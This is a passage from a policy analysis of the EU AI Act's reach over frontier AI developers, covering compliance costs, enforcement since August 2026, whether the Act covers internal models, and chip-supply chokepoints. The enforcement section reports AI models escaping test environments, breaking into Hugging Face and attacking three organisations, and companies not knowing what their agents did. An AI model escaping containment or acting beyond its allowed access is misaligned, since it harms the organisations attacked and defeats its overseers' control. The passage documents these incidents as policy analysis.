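Siegmann and Anderljung treat the company's response as two decisions. It first decides whether to stay in the regulated market. If it stays, it sells the compliant version everywhere when

R1 − V1 > R2 − V2 − F − D

Both sides measure profit outside the regulated market. R1 is the revenue there from the compliant version, and R2 is the revenue from a separate, non-compliant one. V1 and V2 are the compliance costs that grow with sales, such as the wages of people who monitor the system. F is the fixed cost of meeting other countries' rules with a separate product, and D is the cost of maintaining two versions. The fixed cost of meeting the original rule appears on neither side because a company that stays in the regulated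 market must pay it either way.

A company can also release late in the regulated market, or break the rule and hope to escape punishment. The following example uses invented numbers to compare all these choices. A developer has annual revenue of $50bn and a profit margin of 50 per cent. A fifth of its revenue comes from the regulated market, so leaving would cost it $5bn a year. The rule it faces requires either documents, changes to the model itself, or two months of official tests before sale.

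| Choice | Documents | Changed model | Two months of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply everywhere | $1bn | $1bn | $4.2bn |
| Comply only in the regulated market | $0.5bn | $2.3bn | $0.8bn |
| Leave for a year | $5bn | $5bn | $5bn |
| Break the rule and risk a fine | $0.45bn | $0.45bn | $0.45bn |
| Break the rule and risk a fine plus a year's closure | $1.95bn | $1.95bn | $1.95bn |

Suppose first that the company obeys the law. It writes the documents only for the regulated market, which costs half as much as writing them for every market. It sells the changed model everywhere, because a separate model would cost $1.3bn more. Because of the tests, it releases the model two months late in the regulated market but on time elsewhere. That delay costs a sixth of the $5bn, or about $0.8bn, while a worldwide delay would cost a sixth of its $25bn total profit. The true loss would be smaller, since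 customers would keep paying for the previous model while they waited.

Only the rule that changes the model spreads to other markets, and only if customers there accept the changed model. If it were slower or refused too many harmless requests, the company might lose 7 per cent of its $20bn profit outside the regulated market, or $1.4bn. That would bring the total cost of selling one version to $2.4bn, so the company would build two versions instead.

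The size of the market matters just as much. If the market provided 2 per cent of revenue instead of 20, leaving would cost $0.5bn a year, and the company would leave rather than spend $1bn on a different model. Most countries' markets are too small to prevent this unless several countries act as one market.

The fine in the example is 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, or $1.5bn. If the company sees a 30 per cent chance of paying it, the expected cost is $0.45bn, which is less than the cost of obeying any of the three rules. The company would produce the documents only if the chance exceeded one in three, and change the model only if it exceeded two in three. A real company would also worry about repeated fines, lawsuits and its reputation, so the example makes breaking the rule look somewhat more attractive than it is.

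If the same 30 per cent chance brings a year's exclusion from the market as well as the fine, the expected cost rises to $1.95bn and obeying becomes the cheapest choice in every column. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict general-purpose models on the market or recall them, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*. These powers probably matter more to a large developer than the fines do.

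The company still has to believe that the regulator would use them. Crum notes that the Trump administration has sided closely with American technology firms and pushed back against EU penalties. The policy writer Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues summarise, thinks that rules with foreign reach worked when few politicians were paying attention, and that this is no longer the case. If American pressure cut the company's estimate of the risk from 30 to 10 per cent, breaking the rule would cost an expected $0.65bn. The company would then obey only the rule on documents, which is the least likely of the three to change a model. Bradford's five conditions do not include the role of the developer's home government, a serious omission for frontier AI.

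### Can a developer keep two versions?

Schwab and colleagues describe two recent essays that disagree about how far AI companies can separate their European business from the rest. In April 2026 Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard's Carr-Ryan Center, argued that AI is easier to divide between markets than data protection was. Under the GDPR, companies had to rebuild the systems that store and process data, and then gained nothing by keeping a weaker set for other countries. An AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the accompanying documents, giving European customers a full risk assessment and others the minimum. This adds little cost because the developer has already paid for the expensive part.

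M. V. Iradukunda, writing for the ILINA Program in October 2025, reached the opposite conclusion about the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties. Iradukunda argued that the Code's safety measures apply to the model as a whole, not to the products built on it, and that companies that sign the Code will follow it worldwide because customising a model for each market costs too much.

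Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where a duty to reduce risks may eventually require changes to the model itself, provided the EU specifies the duty early enough. The dispute is therefore narrower than it first appears, and is mostly about which safety measures a developer has to build into the model and which it can add afterwards.

In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model, so it was already offering two versions that differed in safety without having trained two models. Anthropic later added a classifier to Fable 5, and a company could in principle switch on a similar classifier in one country and leave it off in another. Much of what regulators call model safety may be just as easy to vary by country.

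A European rule usually depends on where the user is. Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to comply with that kind of rule cheaply, by checking internet addresses or offering a different product in European app stores. The worldwide shutdown that month seems to suggest that companies cannot separate their users this way, but Anthropic's problem was that it could not sort them by nationality.

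Other measures are much harder to limit to one market. Securing a model's weights only in Europe would not protect them, since a thief could steal a copy kept elsewhere. If a company removes dangerous biology papers from the training data, the model lacks that knowledge in every country unless the company pays for a second training run. GPT-3 cost about $4.6m to train in 2020. If costs have since grown by a factor of 2.4 a year, the rate given earlier for frontier models, a leading model now costs very roughly $0.9bn, which makes a second run far harder to justify. Test results also have effects outside the market that required them. A developer that learns from a test done for EU regulators that its model can help to build a weapon would have trouble explaining to an American court why it did nothing.

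Iradukunda is probably right about measures like these, and Christoph about most of the rest. But developers often choose how to comply. If a rule only bars a model from giving users dangerous help, a local filter may satisfy it and will usually be the cheapest option. A regulator that wants its rule to reach other countries has to require something that no filter can provide.

Documents can still spread because reusing them saves companies work. In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) imagines a compliance team deciding whether to write a safety report for Europe alone or one that other regulators could use. If the EU set a common format that listed the model version tested, the testers' access and the hazards they covered, an official in Tokyo or Canberra could rely on the same report, and the company would not have to prepare five different packages. This would give more governments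 good information about frontier models, though it would not by itself make the models safer.

### What has spread so far

The Thomson Reuters Foundation analysed 2,973 companies worldwide and found that 47 per cent of those citing the AI Act in their disclosures have their headquarters outside the EU, according to Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026). The foundation calls this a Brussels effect that is "not yet broad-based" but is strongest where companies have most to gain from following EU rules.

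This is weak evidence for the de facto form. A Japanese firm that sells in Germany has to follow the Act there, so mentioning the Act in a report may show only that the firm knows about it. It would be a Brussels effect only if the firm also applied the rules in Japan. Most of the 2,973 companies also presumably use AI rather than build frontier models, so we can infer little from the figure about how developers train those models.

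The de jure effect, in which other governments copy the Act, has been weaker than the Act's supporters hoped. Siegmann and Anderljung thought that governments might copy it because they admired the text, because the EU promoted it in international bodies, because companies that already complied lobbied for it at home, or because the EU made it a condition of trade. They considered trade conditions implausible for AI and found only one earlier case of company lobbying spreading an EU rule. They were more optimistic that governments would use the Act as a blueprint. But CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* finds few copies. Peru has passed two laws that resemble the Act, though analysts doubt that the country can enforce them, and only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks.

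Siegmann and Anderljung named California as the most likely route for EU rules into American law. California did legislate on frontier models, but the main terms in SB 53, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", have no direct counterpart in the EU's rules, according to a comparison that Schwab and colleagues cite. California seems to have noticed the same problem as the EU and written its own rules to address it. Crum expects this to be the usual pattern. He argues that governments facing an uncertain technology watch one another and borrow what works, so the EU will learn from others about as much as they learn from it. The EU's AI Act leaves many details open, which makes it harder to copy but easier to revise.

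Wider copying of the Act might not be good either. According to Crum, Marco Almada and Anca Radu argue that the Act tries to protect fundamental rights with methods designed for product safety, which are too narrow for that purpose. Countries that copied the Act would have the same weakness in their own laws.

### Would such rules help China catch up?

American developers sell far more in Europe than Chinese ones do, so a European rule may slow the Americans more. Siegmann and Anderljung found the same asymmetry in 2022, when most Chinese technology companies sold little abroad and the exceptions, such as ByteDance with TikTok, already kept their foreign products separate. Several Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, which reduces the EU's influence over them further because a European firm can use such a model without buying anything from China. The EU can regulate that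 firm, but the firm can only adjust a finished model.

The objection is therefore right about the direction of the effect, but its size is much less certain. In the invented example, changing the model cost the developer 4 per cent of its annual profit, which would be unlikely to decide a technological race. Lost time would matter more. If the United States leads by six and a half to nine months, a one-month delay uses up between 11 and 15 per cent of the lead. But a company that postpones a public release can keep using the model internally to build the next one, so the lead would keep shrinking only if the rule slowed each round of training.

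Some rules might even help American developers. A rule requiring them to protect model weights from theft costs them money, but also makes it harder for a Chinese competitor to steal a model that took a year to develop.

The value of a rule that slows the leading companies also depends on how hard AGI would be to control. If its developer could control it easily, who built it first would matter a great deal, and even a month's delay might be too long. If control is hard, the leading companies need time to work on it, and a rule that slows them could be worth having even though a less careful competitor gains some ground. People who disagree about European rules often disagree about how hard control would be.

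### Military projects

An army that builds a model for its own use does not sell it, so the army can't be threatened with losing access to a market. If AGI came out of a secret government programme in the United States or China, conditions on sales in Europe would therefore do almost nothing to shape it.

For now, though, the leading models come from commercial developers, and governments use versions of them. If a European rule changed an underlying model's training data or tuning, the change would reach the versions that soldiers and intelligence agencies use, unless the developer trained a separate model for them. If a company complied by adding filters instead, the rule would not reach those versions, because the company could remove the filters for a government customer, much as Anthropic gave its cyber-defence partners a less restricted model.

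A defence ministry can also afford a separate model when other customers cannot. In the invented example, a separate model cost $1.3bn more than a single version, and a large military could decide to pay the difference. Militaries are more likely to do so as AI becomes more important to national security, so a market rule might lose its influence over military models just as they become most dangerous.

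## What the EU AI Act has changed so far

The EU AI Act is the main test so far of how much power a large market gives a government over frontier developers based elsewhere. The Act's duties on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. By early December the Commission had questioned dozens of developers and was preparing formal proceedings against two of them, but it had not fined any developer or restricted any model.

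### Which models the duties cover

A GPAI model must display "significant generality", which is hard to measure, so the Commission's guidelines add a rough numerical test. A model probably counts if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act. But *Generally Speaking* (2025), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, points out that the Commission's AI Office alone enforces the GPAI duties, so a developer that disagrees with the guidelines has to be ready to go to court.

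Every provider of general-purpose AI models must document its model for regulators and for companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Developers that publish a model's weights under an open licence can be exempt from some of the documentation, unless the model carries systemic risk, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The exemption therefore does not cover the most capable open Chinese models.

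A developer must notify the Commission if its model's training compute passes 10^25 operations, the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk, though it can argue that the model is less capable than expected for that amount of compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. A simple majority of the panel is enough to issue an alert, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

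The threshold of 10^25 operations may soon be too low. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's detailed safety rules assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow them. In a statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed the threshold within a few years, and urge the Commission to raise it or find a better criterion. A higher threshold would let a small office concentrate on the leading models, but it might exempt a company such as Mistral from the extra duties.

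Article 55 of the Act contains those extra duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including by deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect both the model and its hardware from cyberattack. The risks the Commission has in mind include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

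### How the Code of Practice makes the duties specific

Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough. The Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published by the Commission in July 2025, gives developers one voluntary way to comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk.

Under the safety chapter, a developer first writes a framework. The framework defines tiers of risk, lists the safeguards each tier requires, and estimates when the developer will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier its existing models have reached. During training, the developer runs quick tests at points chosen in advance, such as after using a given amount of computing power. Before release, it identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they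 are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It reports the results to the AI Office.

Signatories also promise to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable (quoted in Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research). This commitment is the nearest thing in the EU's rules to an order to stop. Developers still write their own criteria for acceptable risk, much as they do under California's SB 53. But the Code requires a "state-of-the-art" framework, so a company cannot comply by faithfully following a weak one. If a leading laboratory adopts a better test, its competitors may have to adopt it too.

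The Code is stricter than SB 53 on some details too. Signatories must submit a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. They normally have to use independent outside testers, and they must state which kinds of attackers their security can stop, including their own employees.

Arab48 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are on the Commission's list of signatories to the Code. In 2025 xAI signed only the safety and security chapter because it objected to the copyright terms. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The leading Chinese developers were also missing from the first list of signatories in August 2025.

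A company that refuses to sign the Code must still obey the Act. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects non-signatories to satisfy the Code's three chapters in some other way. Meta may therefore have gained little by refusing except the freedom to choose its methods, and it risks the office finding them inadequate.

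### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A regulation in force since 10 August sets out practical details, including how a developer must give the Commission technical access to a model and how the Commission selects outside experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply (datenschutz notizen), though this extension matters less with each new release.

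The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August 2026 (on the 24th according to Mätzler, on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). One set covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the office.

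Mondaq calls the requests legally binding, but Mätzler gives their title as "Simple request for information". Under the EU's procedure for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request, though it risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. It is unclear whether the same applies to GPAI models, and therefore whether developers were free to ignore the first round.

The Commission also responded to AI models escaping from test environments. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July. Anthropic's Claude had attacked three organisations during tests in which Anthropic's partner Irregular had mistakenly left the model connected to the real internet. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

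OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). On 6 November it sent further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. She told reporters that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies did not always know what their own agents were doing. This seriously limits any reporting duty, because a company can report only what it has noticed.

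The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies.

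The AI Office may not have enough people to take such cases far. Before its full powers began, it had just over 140 staff, including just over 40 in the AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary reply by Virkkunen reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The people who led the Code's safety drafting wanted 100 staff in that unit and 200 working on the Act overall. They also complained that nobody in the office was assigned to follow frontier AI, because everyone was busy with urgent deadlines.

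The Commission has since brought in outside expertise. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, became its lead scientific adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. On 9 October, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control, how well people can monitor models, and self-improving AI, according to the European Commission. The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself (etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026)). Until these are ready, it will depend heavily on tests by developers and the evaluators those developers hire.

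### What developers have done differently

Safety frameworks are the most visible change in developers' conduct, but the leading companies wrote theirs before the Act required them. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that same month, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks. The Act became law in August 2024, and its GPAI duties began a year later. Some companies may have acted early because they expected regulation, but voluntary practice probably shaped the Code more than the reverse.

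Changes after August 2025 are harder to attribute to the EU AI Act, because developers soon had to prepare for California's SB 53 as well. The EU duties began that month, but penalties did not follow until August 2026. SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect, with penalties, in January 2026. A company that improved its framework in early 2026 could have been responding to either law, or only to concerns about its customers and reputation.

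The main contribution of the Act's duty to summarise training content is that it asks for more detail than California law does. SB 53 has no such duty, but a separate California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to describe their training data since January 2026. A year after the Act's duty began, the AI Office had to write to more than 30 companies because they had published no detailed summary.

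When an AI model launches late in the EU or is unavailable there, that is not by itself evidence that the AI Act is the cause. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the United States in March 2023 and in the EU only in July, after questions from Ireland's privacy regulator. In September 2024, Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 barred users based in the EU from the models that can process images. Both cases came before the GPAI duties, and privacy law explains them better. Europeans lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a US government order.

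The Act has most clearly changed what developers tell a regulator. OpenAI and Anthropic have had to explain to the AI Office escapes in their own test environments, and signatories to the Code send it reports on their models that they don't have to publish. SB 53 gives a California agency some of the same information, but the Act also gives officials in Brussels the right to demand more and to inspect the models themselves. Outsiders could easily underestimate the Act's effect, because a developer may have changed its training or safeguards to satisfy the Code and recorded this only in a confidential report.

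Mistral might offer a cleaner comparison because the Act applies to it but SB 53 does not, as its models fall below the California law's threshold of 10^26 operations. If Mistral strengthened its testing after signing the Code, SB 53 would be a poor explanation. The change would show how the Act can affect a European company near the frontier, but not whether a leading American company would respond in the same way.

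### Models that stay inside the company

The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, so the Act may not have applied to it. The Act covers companies that place GPAI models on the EU market. Its definition of these models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and another clause exempts testing before that point. The lawyers Constantin mentions argue that the companies' tests therefore fall outside the Act.

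A Commission official has taken a position between the two, saying that the office will not apply the rules during testing but that they apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official believes this happened with Hugging Face (quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). Under this interpretation, the Commission could punish an escape but could not require better containment beforehand.

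Bloomberg reports a second argument, that an escape may reveal a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Act's text gives this some support, since Article 55 covers risks that arise from a model's development as well as its sale. The Code also treats risk assessment as continuous, including before release. The argument is strongest for a model that the company later sells in Europe, because nobody disputes that the Act eventually covers that model. It is much weaker for a model that the company never sells.

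Pistillo argues in detail that the Act can reach even those models. The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which combines a model with the software it needs to do things. A company puts a system "into service" if it supplies the system for its own use in the EU. Under recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model counts as being on the market if its developer has built it into such a system. A laboratory that uses an AI agent to do research has almost certainly given the agent tools and access to code, and has therefore built a system. The duties on GPAI models would then apply even if no customer had ever bought the model.

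The words "in the EU" are a problem for this argument, because the leading American laboratories do most of their work in California. Pistillo answers that the Act also covers foreign systems if people use their output in the EU. The Act might therefore apply to a company that sent its agent's findings to researchers in a European office. That seems a fragile basis for regulating a frontier model, since the company could stop sending the findings.

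Recital 97 is another obstacle because it excludes models used only for internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A laboratory could claim that its research agent fits this exclusion, but the claim is less convincing if the agent is helping to build the company's next product.

The Act also exempts models that a developer has built and used solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo proposes reading this exemption narrowly, borrowing from EU chemicals law, which separates small experiments under controlled conditions from work to develop a product or scale up its manufacture. On this reading, training a small deceptive model to study deception would count as science, while using a model to train its successor more efficiently would count as product development. The analogy is useful but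 imperfect, because some pure science, such as particle physics at CERN, is enormous in scale, and a general discovery about learning can end up in a commercial model.

Pistillo calls it an open question whether the Act covers internal models, and a court could decide either way. There is also a practical argument for covering them. If the Act covered other AI systems for internal use but not these models, it would regulate a laboratory's weaker tools and leave out its most capable ones. But the conclusion that the Act covers internal models depends on several disputed steps, whereas SB 53 expressly covers the catastrophic risks of internal use.

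The gap matters more if companies keep their best models to themselves. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and a company could hold a later model back for much longer and use it to design successors. If the Commission won the legal argument, it might still fine the company, but there would be no sales of the model for it to block.

### Will enforcement survive political pressure?

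The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they now apply from August 2028, a year later than before, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. The Omnibus did not delay the duties on GPAI models, and the Commission's powers over their providers began on schedule.

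The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover (The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026)). The delays mostly helped companies that build or use AI products, many of them European. Frontier developers got no comparable relief, which is some evidence that the part of the Act aimed at them is better able to withstand political pressure than the rest.

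In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht doubts that this will last, though he accepts that the Code's safety chapter implements the Act well. He argues that a frontier developer will ask the US government for help as soon as a duty becomes a real burden, and that the EU will then give way. On this view, the Act has lasted so far because it has required little of developers.

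The Trump administration has shown that it is willing to put pressure on the EU over its technology laws. Trump has accused the EU of using them to target American companies. In August 2025 he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. That December the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the EU's digital laws, from entering the United States. Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would give Trump a new reason to act on his threats.

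The best evidence against Leicht comes from another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, which limits how dominant platforms can favour their own services. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million under it, despite the threats. In September Google changed its search results so that they no longer favoured its other services, according to etailment.

But the sum was well under 1 per cent of Google's annual revenue, and the Digital Markets Act allows up to 10 per cent. Frontier AI is also more sensitive than search results, because Trump treats American dominance in it as a national goal. The Google case makes a general collapse of enforcement unlikely, but it is weaker evidence that the EU would keep a leading model off its market for months while Trump threatened tariffs.

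The EU's requests are easier to defend when American developers have already accepted the same thing at home. Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies agreed to outside auditors in the White House accord of September 2026, so they would have some trouble presenting the AI Office's questions about independent testing as a foreign attack. Several US states are also investigating the summer's incidents, as Virkkunen pointed out in Lisbon. But the EU's law adds less if it keeps close to American demands, and Leicht already doubts that the Act achieves much beyond SB 53.

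The planned proceedings could show whether the EU can go further. A fine would be only modest evidence that it can, because a company could pay it and carry on as before. A requirement that OpenAI or Anthropic contain its models better during tests would be stronger evidence, if the Commission kept the requirement after Washington objected. Neither company could easily limit such a change to Europe, since the tests take place before there is a European version to sell.

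## Chips, chip-making machines and energy as bargaining power

A rule on selling AI models does not apply to a model that its developer keeps for itself or builds for an army, but that model still needs chips and electricity. A government that controls those supplies could in principle slow any project, including a secret one. The Netherlands, Germany, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan all supply goods that American developers cannot yet get elsewhere in large enough quantities.

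### Who supplies what

Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon with lithography machines, which project patterned light. The Dutch company ASML had 94 per cent of the lithography market in 2025, according to a JPMorgan estimate in The Business Times' *ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA*. Only ASML makes machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which the smallest circuits require. EUV machines cost about $200m each and are almost sold out through 2027. Nikon and Canon in Japan, and a few Chinese firms, make only deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type.

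ASML depends in turn on the German company Zeiss for its lenses and mirrors, as UA.News' *Netherlands rejects US attempt to restrict ASML sales to China* points out. The blog longform.social found in ASML's annual report that ASML had lent Zeiss €1.9 billion by the end of 2025, partly to expand Zeiss's factories, because a second supplier would not be economic. Germany could therefore hold up new machines too.

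TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. The research firm TrendForce estimated that TSMC earned about 70 per cent of contract chipmaking revenue in mid-2025, and its share of the most advanced chips is higher. Samsung and Intel are the main alternatives.

Each AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. The speed of that connection typically limits how large a model can be and how quickly it can respond, according to *New Momentum, Old Problems*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. South Korea's SK Hynix had about 62 per cent of the HBM market in the second quarter of 2025, according to the research firm Counterpoint. Samsung and the American company Micron had nearly all the rest.

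Japanese firms make most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lithography machines print on, and Tokyo Electron dominates the market for machines that apply it.

Energy and building sites are much more widely available than chips or the machines that make them. Chatham House, a London policy institute, points to cheap fossil fuel in the Gulf states and to the cool climates of Sweden, Finland and Canada, where data centres need less power for cooling. The Gulf also has capital, and Abu Dhabi's investment fund MGX is helping to build Europe's largest AI campus in France. Chatham House reports that the power needed to train frontier models doubles every year, and thinks energy could plausibly be the main bottleneck by 2030, even for the United States.

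### What makes an input a chokepoint

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, 2019) explains how governments gain power from economic networks, which tend to run through a few hubs. A government with jurisdiction over a hub can cut others off (the "chokepoint effect") or use the hub to gather information about them (the "panopticon effect"), but only if it has the laws and institutions to do so.

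The government with that power may not be the government of the country where the hub is based. SWIFT, which carries payment messages between banks, is based in Belgium. In 2018 it cut off Iranian banks under the threat of American sanctions, although the EU opposed those sanctions.

An input to AI is a chokepoint if few suppliers can provide it and buyers would need a long time to replace it. A chokepoint gives whoever controls it more power if buyers need a continuing supply or regular service, and if the controller is legally free to withhold it. The table applies these four conditions, using rough estimates of replacement time.

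| Input | Suppliers | Time to replace | Continuing need | Freedom to withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines (Netherlands, Germany) | One | Probably a decade or more | Parts and maintenance | Limited by US parts and EU law |
| Advanced chips (Taiwan) | One dominant, two others | Several years | For growth only | Limited by need for US protection |
| HBM (South Korea) | Three, one of them American | A few years | With each new chip | Limited by US technology and protection |
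| Photoresist and tools (Japan) | A few | Months to years | Constant for photoresist | Limited by US protection |
| Energy and sites (Gulf, Nordic countries, Canada) | Many | One to three years | Constant | Considerable |

Energy does not meet the first condition. If Norway refuses a developer a grid connection, the developer can build in Texas, so cheap power works better as an offer than as a threat. EUV machines come closest to meeting all four conditions, but it is doubtful that the jurisdiction controlling them is free to use them as leverage.

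### Who decides what ASML sells?

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC, China's biggest chipmaker. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* reports that American officials then looked for a way to block the sale. US rules let them require a licence for many foreign-made goods if American components made up more than 25 per cent of the value, but an audit found that the EUV machine fell below that level.

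So Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Dutch Prime Minister Mark Rutte to stop the sale, and in July 2019 White House officials gave Rutte an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. The licence had expired unused on 30 June, and the Dutch government did not renew it, very probably because of American pressure. The government would not discuss the case.

The United States relied less on persuasion the next time. In September 2023 the Dutch began to require licences for ASML's better DUV machines. They also partly revoked a licence ASML already held, which affected a few Chinese customers, according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024). In October the United States restricted two older models on its own authority, citing the American parts in them, according to XM's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from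 US*. The 25 per cent threshold no longer protected ASML, because the US export-control office, BIS, sets no minimum American content for certain lithography machines meant for advanced chips unless the exporting country has its own control.

Dutch members of parliament asked what this meant for national sovereignty. In September 2024 the government regained the licensing decision by introducing its own requirement for the two models, a control the Americans wanted. ASML then had to apply to The Hague instead of Washington (ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024)).

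The Netherlands went along partly because it agreed with the United States. In January 2025 Prime Minister Dick Schoof said that the Biden administration had "pushed very hard" but that the two countries were aligned on China (Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025)). By 2026 they were no longer aligned. The *MATCH Act* (2026), a bill before the US Congress, would give allies 150 days, or 240 with an extension, to stop selling China any immersion DUV machines, the more capable kind of DUV. If an ally refused, the United States would extend its own controls to that ally's machines or restrict the use of American components in them. As introduced, the bill covers foreign products with any controlled American content, and those containing a chip presumably made with American technology.

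Dutch Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma went to Washington in June to argue that controls must be voluntary, according to The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*, and in November his government formally rejected the bill. But by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. They had softened one part, letting companies apply for permission to service restricted machines at many Chinese plants, which the original text would have required the United States to refuse. Washington had wanted the Dutch to stop such servicing since at least April 2024 (Fortune (2024)).

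The Dutch government has delayed American restrictions, but it has eventually limited exports of each type of chip-making machine that Washington seriously wanted controlled. It may still be able to withhold machines from the American supply chain, because US export law can stop ASML from selling to China but cannot force it to sell to TSMC. However, the United States could respond to a Dutch embargo by blocking exports of the light sources that ASML builds in San Diego for its EUV machines, which could leave ASML unable to finish those machines for any customer.

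Dutch law also limits which exports the government can block. CSIS says that the Netherlands and Japan cannot control goods outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries on exports with military uses. This seems overstated for the Netherlands, since EU law lets member states require licences for other goods on public security grounds, and the Dutch used that power for DUV machines. But the government would find it much harder to persuade a court that selling to Taiwan threatens Dutch security.

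### What an embargo would do

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the total computing power of the world's installed AI chips doubles in a year, and better software triples what developers can do with each chip. Effective compute, the product of the two, would grow sixfold (2 × 3). If Taiwan and every other supplier stopped selling new chips, only the software would improve, and effective compute would grow threefold. Developers would then need nearly 20 months to achieve the sixfold growth that would otherwise take a year.

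Developers under an embargo would keep every chip and model they already had, so the embargo could not stop a company using an existing dangerous model. Developers could also move chips from serving customers to research. If they raised research's share from half to three-quarters, effective compute for research would grow 4.5-fold in the first year, despite the embargo. But researchers need compute to test new software, so software progress might slow too.

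An embargo on machines works more slowly, because existing factories keep making chips. Say the world has 100 units of compute and its factories can add 100 in the first year. The total reaches 200 with or without new machines. To double again in the second year, the factories would have to add 200, but without new machines they can add only 100, so the total reaches 300 instead of 400.

| | Effective compute after one year | After two years |
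|---|---|---|
| No embargo | 6 times | 36 times |
| No new machines | 6 times | 27 times |
| No new chips | 3 times | 9 times |

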